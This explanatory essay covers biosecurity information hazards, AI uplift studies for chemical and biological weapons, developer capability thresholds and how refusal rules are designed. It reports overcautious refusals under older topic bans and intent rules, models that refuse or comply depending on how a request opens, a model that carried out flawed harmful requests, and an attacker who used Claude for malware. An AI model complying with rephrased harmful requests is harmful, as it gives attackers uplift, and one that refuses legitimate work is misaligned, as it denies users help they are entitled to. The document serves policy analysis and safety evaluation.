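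A detail that is already on the internet can still be hazardous to share, because sharing it can draw attackers' attention to it (an attention hazard). There are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker has to search for a good one. A report that ranks a country's worst vulnerabilities removes much of the need to search. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leading figure in al-Qaeda, told a colleague by email that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept worrying aloud about how simple they were to make. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) cites this email in its advice to newcomers to the field. Lewis and colleagues give an older example, in which Japan took Western powers' public renunciation of germ warfare in the Geneva Protocol as a sign that the weapons were useful and started its own programme.

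Few people would conclude that the protocol should have been kept secret. Bostrom thinks it is often best to do nothing about an information hazard, because the benefits of the information far outweigh its risks. Clumsy suppression can also backfire, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir, became a bestseller when Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

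AI researchers now apply the same categories to their own results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much models help people with little biology training, describes its own finding as an attention hazard. The researchers published it anyway because they believed that hiding it would hold back safeguards and leave officials with an outdated picture of the risk.

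### Who learns it, and what they could do with it

Lewis and colleagues argue that the right amount of disclosure depends on the people involved as well as on the information. They therefore reject the common description of these decisions as a choice of some point on a scale from openness to secrecy. A fact about weapons production might be dangerous in the hands of a hostile state but useless to a lone terrorist with no laboratory, whereas one person with a computer could exploit a flaw in banking software.

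How easily an attacker could find the information without help also depends on who the attacker is. An easily discovered fact is fairly safe to publish if the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated states, because they probably have it already. If there are many unskilled attackers, publishing the same fact could give some of them an insight they would never have reached alone. The fact that an expert could work something out is therefore a good argument for publishing it only when the likely attackers are experts.

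Most attacks require several pieces of knowledge. Lewis and colleagues consider the hardest remaining piece to obtain the most hazardous. This may be a broadly useful technique or a practical knack rather than an experimental result. Information is also more dangerous when it can make up for something attackers lack, such as money or skill.

The danger can grow after publication. Scientists put the smallpox genome online before anyone could build a virus from its sequence. In 2004 the Fink Report, an influential American report, still favoured making all pathogen sequences public. One expert quoted in *Anonymous answers*, a set of eleven interviews about information hazards by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks that advice is now wrong because DNA is so much easier to make. The expert doubts that anything can be done about the smallpox sequences already available but would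 not publicise those of new pandemic threats. Since publication is irreversible, a short delay to ask for advice usually does less harm than a mistaken release, although people can die while a warning is delayed.

When information does need to get out, Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages attackers relative to defenders. This is harder when there are two threats. With H5N1, they suggest counting nature as one of the bad actors, because withholding the mutations hampers surveillance of the natural virus. Options between full disclosure and secrecy include checking who receives the data, or publishing a finding in technical language without pointing out how someone could abuse it.

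That last option can easily fail, as it did after researchers used purchased DNA to synthesize horsepox, a relative of smallpox that does not cause disease in humans. According to *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), publishing the methods prompted media coverage that spelled out what they implied for more dangerous viruses. Scientists do this too. Another expert in the 80,000 Hours interviews complained about colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write a second one explaining exactly how to misuse it.

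### A ladder of detail

An author seldom has to choose between telling everything and saying nothing, because the same subject can usually be described at several levels of detail. Public debate needs the general levels far more than the specific ones. One such subject is the checks for dangerous sequences that companies selling made-to-order DNA are supposed to run on orders.

| Level of detail | Example | What public debate needs |
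|---|---|---|
| A risk exists | Someone might buy DNA to make a dangerous virus | Essential, because nobody can ask for protection from an unknown risk |
| How large it is | How likely this is, and how many people it could kill | Needed to decide how much money and inconvenience the risk justifies |
| Class of weakness | Some sellers do not check their orders properly | Usually needed, because the remedy depends on it |
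| Specific target | The names of those sellers | Rarely needed at first, though the sellers and their regulator need it at once |
| Working steps | How to get a forbidden order past a check | Not needed, except by the people repairing the check |

Bakerlee and Alexanian draw the line in much the same place. They are comfortable discussing the fact that some DNA sellers screen orders badly, and that journalists ordered fragments of a viral genome in 2006, but they would not circulate a list of those sellers. They would also let a discussion group imagine a respiratory virus with a 99% death rate and the contagiousness of measles, provided nobody speculates about the biology behind it. For AI, they accept discussion of how well models give information about well-known weapons agents, but are warier of discussing how well models invent new ones.

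Being vague about the size of a risk can leave readers with an exaggerated impression of it. One expert told 80,000 Hours that stories about a weapon built in a garage in two months inspire attackers more than the truth, which is that building one involves years of work, great expense and a good chance of getting caught. On this view, an honest account of the obstacles makes an attack less attractive, and authors can give one without explaining how to overcome them.

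There is a democratic reason to name the target eventually. If a seller ignores private warnings for a year, its customers and the legislature have a legitimate interest in knowing which company it is. Security researchers handle this with a disclosure deadline.

The ladder is least useful for idea hazards, where the top level may be the most dangerous. Another of the interviewed experts pointed out that in the early 1940s, the fact that an atomic bomb was possible was itself a closely guarded secret. Anyone who thinks they have noticed a new kind of threat should therefore not begin by announcing that it exists. Bakerlee and Alexanian advise beginners to use well-known historical cases and avoid brainstorming new threats.

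*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on modelling AI risks similarly supported sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Some noted that a model's structure, meaning which factors affect which, is often more useful to others than its exact numbers, and less sensitive.

### An expected-harm calculation

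Suppose a virologist discovers a weakness in a vaccine. In this example, which uses invented numbers, publishing the details would raise the yearly chance of an attack by 1 in 100,000, and an attack would kill a million people. Publication would therefore cause an expected 10 deaths a year. This is a long-run average, since almost every year would pass without an attack and a very rare one would bring a million deaths. Publication would also help other laboratories improve the vaccine, which would save an expected 30 lives a year, mostly in natural outbreaks. On average, publishing would save a net 20 lives a year.

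Changing one input at a time gives very different results.

| Change to the invented example | Expected deaths caused per year | Expected lives saved per year | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 30 | 20 saved |
| Chance of attack rises by 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 30 | 70 lost |
| Chance of attack rises by 1 in a million | 1 | 30 | 29 saved |
| An attack would kill 100,000 people | 1 | 30 | 29 saved |
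| The better vaccine saves only 5 lives a year | 10 | 5 | 5 lost |
| Only vaccine laboratories receive the details | 1 | 25 | 24 saved |

The decision whether to publish changes if publication would raise the yearly chance of an attack by more than 3 in 100,000. Nobody can reliably distinguish an increase that large from one of 1 in 100,000, because such attacks are too rare to provide enough data.

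This kind of uncertainty can raise the expected harm well above the middle estimate. If the virologist considers increases of 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 equally likely, the expected number of deaths is the average of 1, 10 and 100, which is 37 a year. That exceeds the 30 lives that publication would save, although the middle estimate of 10 deaths does not. Lewis and colleagues therefore treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution in most cases. But the benefits can also be far larger than the middle estimate, and a careful author has to allow for that too. A vaccine that happened to stop a natural pandemic, for example, might save millions of lives.

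Timing also matters. If the better vaccine takes ten years to arrive, publication causes 100 expected deaths before it saves anyone, and it takes another five years to offset them. Sharing the details only with vaccine laboratories does slightly better than full publication in this example, but only if someone can choose the laboratories and trust them. Governments failed to set up such an arrangement for H5N1.

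Authors who expect others to discover the information soon often regard withholding it as pointless. Bakerlee and Alexanian test this view with invented numbers. They imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years and will become widely known in ten years whatever anyone does. If it becomes known today, the world is exposed to it for 30 years instead of 20, or 50% longer. The extra risk is half of 5%, or 2.5% of the total. They express this as 2.5 percentage points, which could mislead. If the chance of a catastrophe over the 30 years were 10%, early publication would raise it to 10.25%, which is still a large effect for one disclosure.

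They also warn that rediscovery can take longer than people expect. Darwin arrived at natural selection about 20 years before Wallace, and when the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley heard the idea, he called himself stupid for not having thought of it.

### Why the most optimistic person decides

When several people hold the same hazardous detail, any one of them can publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this makes harmful publication likely even if everyone has good intentions. Each person estimates the value of publishing with some error. Even if the average estimate is about right, the person with the most favourable estimate goes ahead and publishes.

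In their model, each person's estimate of the value of publishing is the true value plus a random error from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person publishes if their estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1, publishing does harm, but a person will still publish if their error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. If N people decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.84^N, which is about 50% for four people and 97% for twenty.

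Lewis (2018) asked in *Horsepox synthesis* whether the horsepox experiment was a real instance of the unilateralist's curse. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) reported that two leading journals rejected the paper describing the experiment before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018. Journals reject papers for many reasons, so the rejections do not prove that the first two considered this one dangerous. But when an author can keep submitting a paper to other journals, the most permissive one decides whether it is published.

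Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each publish the same information become less willing to act alone. The most natural way is to consult the others first, but nobody may know who the others are, and telling them may itself reveal the detail in question. A person can also require a higher estimate of the value of publishing before going ahead. In one version of the model, where publishing is as likely to be good as bad, the best threshold rises from 0 for one person to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore treats the curse as a problem only for people who fail to allow for it. Few people could calculate the threshold for a real case, so it may work better for them to imagine a vote among everyone able to publish and act on the likely result, even if they disagree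 with it.

The obvious objection is Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, which most officials with access to the documents would presumably have voted against. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget the others, and that the imaginary vote could include the public, who might have supported Ellsberg. They concede that defiance may have done more good than harm in periods when scholars were too deferential.

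Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks institutions often solve the problem already. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because years of testing will follow. Armstrong would worry about the curse mainly with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies. Publishing a dangerous biological detail can involve all three, and no process like a clinical trial follows publication to prevent a reader from misusing the detail.

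The curse also works in reverse, because if any reviewer can block a passage, the most pessimistic one decides. At a 2025 National Academies workshop, James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience said that reviewers of a report the company had written with Microsoft held widely varying opinions, depending on their tolerance for risk. The most cautious could have an outsized influence because editing tended to continue until everyone was satisfied. The American Society for Microbiology has a committee that discusses sensitive papers as a group. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told the same workshop that the committee had asked authors for changes but had not yet rejected a paper on safety or security grounds. A joint decision of this sort seems better than individual vetoes or leaving authors to judge their own work.

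### The case against caution

Some of the strongest criticism of secrecy comes from within biosecurity. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours is usually unimpressed by the supposedly dangerous information that colleagues share in confidence. This expert thinks that a few people have gained great influence by citing information hazards, and that they are wrong too often on questions others can check to be trusted on the rest. Bostrom raised the same worry in 2011, quoting Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that for many insiders, access to secrets "is the chief source of their power".

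Secrecy also makes it hard to enter the field. Another interviewee had trouble defining the problem at first because nobody would explain it. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a forum post by a researcher in the effective altruism movement, describes newcomers who defer to a handful of senior people and focus on a short list of approved projects, such as protective equipment and ultraviolet light. Senior people cannot easily correct them, because explaining why an idea is hazardous can spread the idea.

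Withholding information also hurts defenders. The staff who screen DNA orders receive only some of the sequences that the US government considers dangerous. One interviewee said this "makes no sense" because it treats the screeners as untrusted outsiders. Open conversation can also stop risky work before it begins. In a forum post on biological information hazards, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish describe a graduate student in the early 1970s who mentioned her laboratory's plan to use a virus to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. A scientist who heard about the plan reminded her supervisor, Paul Berg, that the virus caused tumours in small animals, a danger the laboratory had not thought through.

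The most serious complaint is that outsiders cannot check a secret argument. The governance post estimates that high-quality powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each and last about five years. A government would want good evidence before spending that much, but advocates who believe the evidence is too dangerous to show are asking for the money on trust. One of the author's mentors reported that such advocacy was already causing a backlash.

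A commenter replied that advocates should give the least hazardous reason that supports a policy. Natural pandemics are enough to justify stockpiling basic equipment, and laboratory accidents can justify developing better respirators, so few policies depend on a detailed account of a terrorist attack. This is sensible advice for choosing examples, but it works less well if an advocate's real reason is a scenario they are keeping secret, because critics will then examine an argument that the decision does not depend on.

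Gregory Lewis, the 2018 paper's lead author, replied to Crawford and colleagues that information hazards are often not the main reason for discretion. Biosecurity is an old field with many governments and established interests, and a newcomer's clumsy remark can alienate people whose support a proposal needs. One interviewee agreed that diplomatic concerns often keep countries from accusing each other of having weapons programmes. These motives are understandable, but they strengthen part of the critics' case. People should not call a topic an information hazard if it is only politically awkward, because the label discourages others from asking why they cannot discuss it.

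Bakerlee and Alexanian concede more than most defenders of such norms. Asked whether their norms damage people's ability to reason, they answered "Agreed, it's awful". They defend the norms as a default for reading groups, where few participants could act on a specific threat. They also say they chose their own priorities mostly from historical cases. An experienced researcher who can take a problem to the people able to fix it has better reasons to discuss the details.

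These eleven anonymous people were all chosen by one organisation, so their views may not represent the field. None of them, including the harshest critics of secrecy, called for publishing working instructions. They disagreed about whether public discussion of a threat inspires attackers, and about how much colleagues should tell one another. The critics' arguments strongly support discussing the existence, size and general nature of a risk, but give much less support to publishing the steps.

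### Keeping a record

A written record answers part of the complaint that nobody can check a secret. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee sign a five-part form whenever it withholds something. The form covers:

1. who could misuse the material, how and on what scale
2. how plausible and how severe the harm is
3. whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce it
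4. what level of disclosure the committee chose
5. the date or event that will prompt a new decision.

A public log would then show the level of disclosure, the review date, the general type of material and the signatories' names, but not the material itself. Outsiders could not judge whether a particular decision was right, but they could see how often an organisation withholds things and whether it ever reviews its decisions, which is more than they usually know now. An author working alone can answer the same five questions on one page and show it to a knowledgeable person who has no stake in the publication.

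## Measuring how much help a model adds

An author filling in that form has to judge how the work might be misused, but an AI developer can run an experiment that gives some people a model and others only a search engine. The difference in performance between the two groups is the uplift. If it is close to zero, blocking the model's answers burdens honest users without hindering attackers, so the case for any restriction depends heavily on this measurement.

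### How an uplift study works

Researchers first choose participants who resemble the people they worry might misuse a model, usually novices. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon set a minimum and a maximum level of education. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Participants in the biology part had passed at least one relevant college-level course but had not finished a degree in the field. People with no training might fail even with excellent help, and experts might not need any help.

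The researchers then divide the participants into two groups, preferably at random. One group can use a model and the web, and the other only the web. It is hard to keep the web-only group from using AI, because search engines now display AI-written answers and participants can open a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns about both problems and adds that the right incentives can dramatically change how participants perform.

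Laboratory studies give volunteers a proxy task, a harmless stand-in that requires skills similar to those needed to make a weapon. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) say that such a task should be safe even when it goes wrong, and hard enough that few people in the comparison group finish it. It should also resemble a step in a realistic threat, have separate stages and produce a result that observers can measure objectively. Difficulty is easy to misjudge. In a 2024 pilot with eight people, described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), even the participants without a model did surprisingly well on every task, which left little room for the model to improve their results.

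Finally, the researchers have to work out how much of the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without a model and 10% succeed with one. That would be a worrying increase, but a study with 75 people per group would see only about four successes without the model and seven or eight with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, a study would need roughly 340 people per group. A small study that finds "no significant difference" may therefore simply have had too few participants to detect one.

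### Two studies in real laboratories

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the web and 77 to use the web plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence but used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Participants received goals without instructions and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

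The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models seriously hindering people or more than doubling their success rate.

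The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The secondary results mostly favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of model users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Model users also finished about six days sooner, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests modest help, though the models may not have helped at all. A tripling is unlikely for these models and users.

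Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, model users became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without access increasingly believed that models would have helped them. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials.

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller study. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience in biology, had to insert a gene into bacteria and get them to produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the web, and the other five could use only the web. Three people with the model completed the three-day procedure on the first attempt, compared with one without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. By the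 end of the second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had succeeded, and chemical analysis confirmed the product in three cases with the model and two without. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should describe how people use a model rather than aim mainly for statistical significance. Their observations make a reasonable case for this. An earlier version of the experiment used a model with video and voice, which kept generating instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. A developer can learn from this where a model's help fails. But someone deciding whether to block biology questions for millions of people also needs to know the size of the effect, which a study of ten participants cannot establish.

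### Biology on a computer

Scale AI, a data company, and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested novices on biology problems that require no laboratory. Their study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had 57 participants and eight sets of tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming problems that took up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each worked either only with models or only without them.

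Models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The study describes this as "4.16 times more accurate", and a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the figure. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in each group. The effect is still large, and the interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, the value that would indicate no effect.

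On a test of practical virology problems, novices with models scored 27.7% and novices without them scored 5.1%. Expert virologists scored 22.2%, although they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%.

In one long design task, the group without models scored slightly higher than the group with them (58.2% against 53.4%). The researchers had given everyone the key published paper, and they suspect that this left little for a model to contribute. If they are right, much of the uplift elsewhere came from models finding the right source rather than explaining it.

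The models alone often outscored the novices using them. Participants received hourly pay with no reward for good answers, which gave them little reason to cheat but perhaps also little reason to persist.

### Why the results differ

| | Hong and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues | *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 10 novices | 57 novices |
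| Models | Several, mid-2025 | ChatGPT o1 | Several, up to mid-2025 |
| Work | Eight weeks in a laboratory | Three days in a laboratory, two attempts | Problems on a computer |
| Success without a model | 6.6% | 1 of 5 at first attempt | About 5% |
| Success with a model | 5.2% | 3 of 5 at first attempt | Over 17% |

The first and third studies used nearly the same generation of models, so newer technology cannot explain the gap between their results. The type of work is a better explanation. A model can supply the answer to a written question, but a person growing cells has to keep them free of contamination and recognise by eye whether they are healthy. People may learn this better from video than from text, which would fit the participants' preference for YouTube.

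How much a model helps also depends on what the user already knows. Hong and colleagues point out that novices may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Trained people can correct a model's mistakes and use the rest, so a trial with novices may provide little evidence of what a model adds to a professional team.

The age of the models matters most when applying these results to the present. A 2023 experiment by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between biological attack plans that teams wrote with and without models. In trials of a similar design in 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan, which biodefence experts then graded. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than those with only the web. Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% on its own in June 2026 on the virology test in which novices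 with 2025 models scored 27.7%. No published laboratory trial of comparable size has tested models of that strength.

### What developers have found

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) said that Claude Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, meaning capabilities that the person could not find anywhere else. This can be consistent with the laboratory trial because the two concern different models, users and tasks. Anthropic was also considering whether it could safely rule out serious help, whereas the trial tested whether its data proved any help. A developer may be unable to rule out serious help even when a trial has not proved any.

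The evidence appears mainly in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions. Anthropic considers an exercise on protecting crops against an imaginary plant disease to be among its strongest evidence. Three plant disease experts and three general microbiologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a defence. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three expert teams, and the graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

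This suggests that the model can make up for missing specialist knowledge. But every team had the model, so nobody knows how far ahead the experts would have been without it, and six teams are too few to show how often generalists would match them. The card describes only one of its human trials as having a web-only group, and that was a chemistry trial with ten people. The public evidence therefore shows more clearly that the model is useful to biologists than that its help is unavailable elsewhere.

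The card also reports that when five teams used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, experts found critical gaps in every plan. The model's answers were often too optimistic, and it sometimes identified a flaw in a request but carried it out anyway. Anthropic could not test the biological designs in practice, so it does not know whether they would have worked.

Amazon's results show why a comparison group is worthwhile. Gupta and colleagues had non-experts plan attacks under controlled conditions and asked specialists to grade the plans without knowing who had used a model. The researchers set their criteria in advance and tested separately whether a model helped people write new plans and improve old ones. Graders considered the instructions in some model-assisted plans as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. If Amazon had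 looked only at the quality of the model's instructions, it might have reported a danger in the other domains as well.

Each method therefore gives only limited evidence of how much help a model adds. A written test measures a model's knowledge, and expert probing reveals the most harmful answers a skilled person can get from it. Planning trials can measure whether people write better plans with a model, but only laboratory trials show whether they can carry out the work.

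### Thresholds, and the models of autumn 2026

Developers turn these findings into decisions using a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which the company has committed to stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these thresholds. OpenAI rates a model's capability as "High" if the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels" and an earlier warning level. In 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic added safeguards to new models without firm proof that the models had reached the relevant level. OpenAI called its decision precautionary because it lacked "definitive evidence".

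Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

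In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the second judgement "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. It decided against CB-2 mainly because the model rarely produced new ideas and showed poor strategic judgement. Anthropic still thought the model might already replace top experts in a few areas, and restricted Fable 5 accordingly. In July it treated the less capable Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 too.

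Anthropic reached the same two verdicts on Mythos 5.1 in September and said it held the CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty". When Mythos 5.2 followed in November, Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The public version, Fable 5.2, still has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

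CB-2 is hard to apply because it depends on comparing a model with a handful of people whose work outsiders rarely see. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision, noted how much the decision relied on labour-intensive evaluations. To the group's knowledge, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for CB-2 in May, with an earlier model. The company also writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and makes the final judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists a revised threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. A company may have good reasons to revise a vague standard, but the revision makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model falls below the threshold only because the threshold changed.

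### Why cyber uplift is easier to observe

A cybersecurity test can measure the dangerous skill directly. Researchers can set up an isolated network with known weaknesses, instruct a model to break in and check whether it succeeds. They can repeat this many times without recruiting volunteers or waiting for cells to grow. Real attacks also leave evidence in malware, server logs and the attackers' accounts with AI companies. Bengio and colleagues cite a case in which an attacker relied heavily on Claude to write malware.

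It is harder to measure how much AI has increased the total number of attacks. One source cited in the report found that attacks on industrial organisations using ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, rose 87% in a year. According to the report, AI probably played only a secondary part in this growth, though some of the attackers probably would not have acted without it. Better detection can also make attacks appear more frequent.

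Controlled tests can also misjudge a model's ability. A score may be too high because the model's training data included the test, or too low because the testers did not bring out everything the model could do. Bengio and colleagues mention outside testers who reportedly built extra software around some models and found greater hacking ability than pre-release tests had shown. Still, a tester who doubts a result can repeat the same attack the next day, which is impossible with an eight-week laboratory trial.

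### The experiments researchers cannot run

The most direct biological test would be to give novices a model and see whether they could make a real weapon. This would be extremely dangerous and could break the law. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who study how AI helps with weapons, or who publish such work, may inadvertently violate national security laws, the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. The results could also be an information hazard, since a precise account of where a model helped would be useful to an attacker. Governments classify much of the relevant data, especially on how states use AI. The public therefore sees mostly results from proxy tasks, and developers withhold some of those too.

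A proxy can overstate or understate what an attacker could do. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and left out the difficulty of obtaining materials, so even a participant who completed every task would have been far from able to carry out a whole project alone. But their volunteers stopped after eight weeks and had little practice with models, while a determined attacker could continue for years and learn to use them well. The researchers warn against taking their result as a worst-case estimate.

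Such trials also take so long that the models are out of date when the results appear. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and by June Anthropic had released Mythos 5. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running a few large studies to find exactly where models help people, then building automated tests of those points for each new release. This would be faster, but the tests would need to be checked regularly against results from real people, because a change in a model's interface can alter how much it helps even when its knowledge stays the same.

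## Writing the rule for what a model may answer

An uplift study can show that a model helps people with virology in general, but it doesn't show which individual questions the model should answer. Developers therefore write rules for which requests the model may answer. They use these rules to train the model, build the classifiers around it and grade the results, so a mistake in a rule affects all three.

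### Four kinds of rule

Suppose a hospital's network administrator asks a model to check an appointment system's code for security holes. A developer could base the rule for whether the model answers on the topic, the user's stated intent, the content of the answer or the user's identity.

The simplest option is to ban a whole topic, in this case breaking into computers. A ban is quick to write, and users cannot get around it by giving a good reason. A developer that suspects a serious danger but doesn't yet know which details matter might sensibly start with one. But the administrator gets no help, and software often recognises a topic by its keywords, which are a poor guide to danger. A dangerous question can contain no alarming words, and requests that begin alike can differ in severity. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal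 and colleagues, 2026) gives four sample requests that all begin by asking the model to scan a private codebase. The mildest asks only for syntax errors, while the most serious also asks for an attack on other people's systems.

Topic bans cause similar trouble outside science. In 2025 Anthropic narrowed its blanket restrictions on political content after users complained that these also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. The new version prohibited deception, disruption of democratic processes and voter targeting.

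A rule based on stated intent would help the administrator, who has a good reason, and refuse someone who announces a plan to rob the hospital. American criminal law takes much the same approach to weapons instructions. But a court can examine evidence of intent, while a model usually has only the user's word, and an attacker can also claim to be an administrator. When Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for the same actions with different opening sentences, all three refused one and carried out the other.

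If the rule limits what an answer may contain, the model might explain the security flaws in the code and how to fix them but decline to write a program that exploits them. An attacker then gains very little by lying. But someone has to decide how much detail is too much in every subject, and an honest expert who needs the missing detail can't get it by explaining why they need it.

A rule based on identity can give that expert the full answer once the hospital has proved who it is. The checks take time, and the rule can fail when someone steals an account or abuses a legitimate one. It also doesn't help people who have no institution to vouch for them.

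Developers combine these rules, and the main change since 2025 has been a shift towards judging the answer.

### Safe completions

OpenAI trained its earlier models to either comply with a request or refuse it, depending mostly on the user's apparent intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this approach went wrong with a question about setting off fireworks from a distance. o3 gave full technical specifications when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

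In August 2025 OpenAI introduced *safe completions* with GPT-5. The model first learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that includes a reason and a safer alternative. When asked the fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld the specifications, referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

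In a second stage of training, one grading model scores each practice answer for safety (*s*) and another scores it for helpfulness (*h*), both from 0 to 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. To use invented scores, complete instructions that clearly break the policy get 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal is safe but almost useless, so it might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A general explanation might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training makes the model more likely to give that kind of answer.

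But under this formula, a more detailed answer that breaks the policy slightly might score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, higher than the fully compliant explanation. Yuan and colleagues describe the policy as a strict constraint, but multiplying the scores lets extra helpfulness make up for a mild violation unless the safety grader penalizes such violations heavily.

The policy behind the safety score also changed, from judging whether the user wanted advice on wrongdoing to judging whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". A model may therefore describe commonly known methods of car theft in broad terms. It should still refuse a user who clearly states a wish to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. A stated good purpose doesn't carry similar weight, which makes sense because attackers have every reason to fake one, while hardly anyone gains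 by faking a bad purpose.

OpenAI tested the method on two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, only the safety training differed. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 real user requests related to illegal activity.

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe, controlled pair | 87% | 90% |
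| Answers rated safe, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful, controlled pair | 30% | 53% |
| Judged the more helpful, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 32% | 56% |

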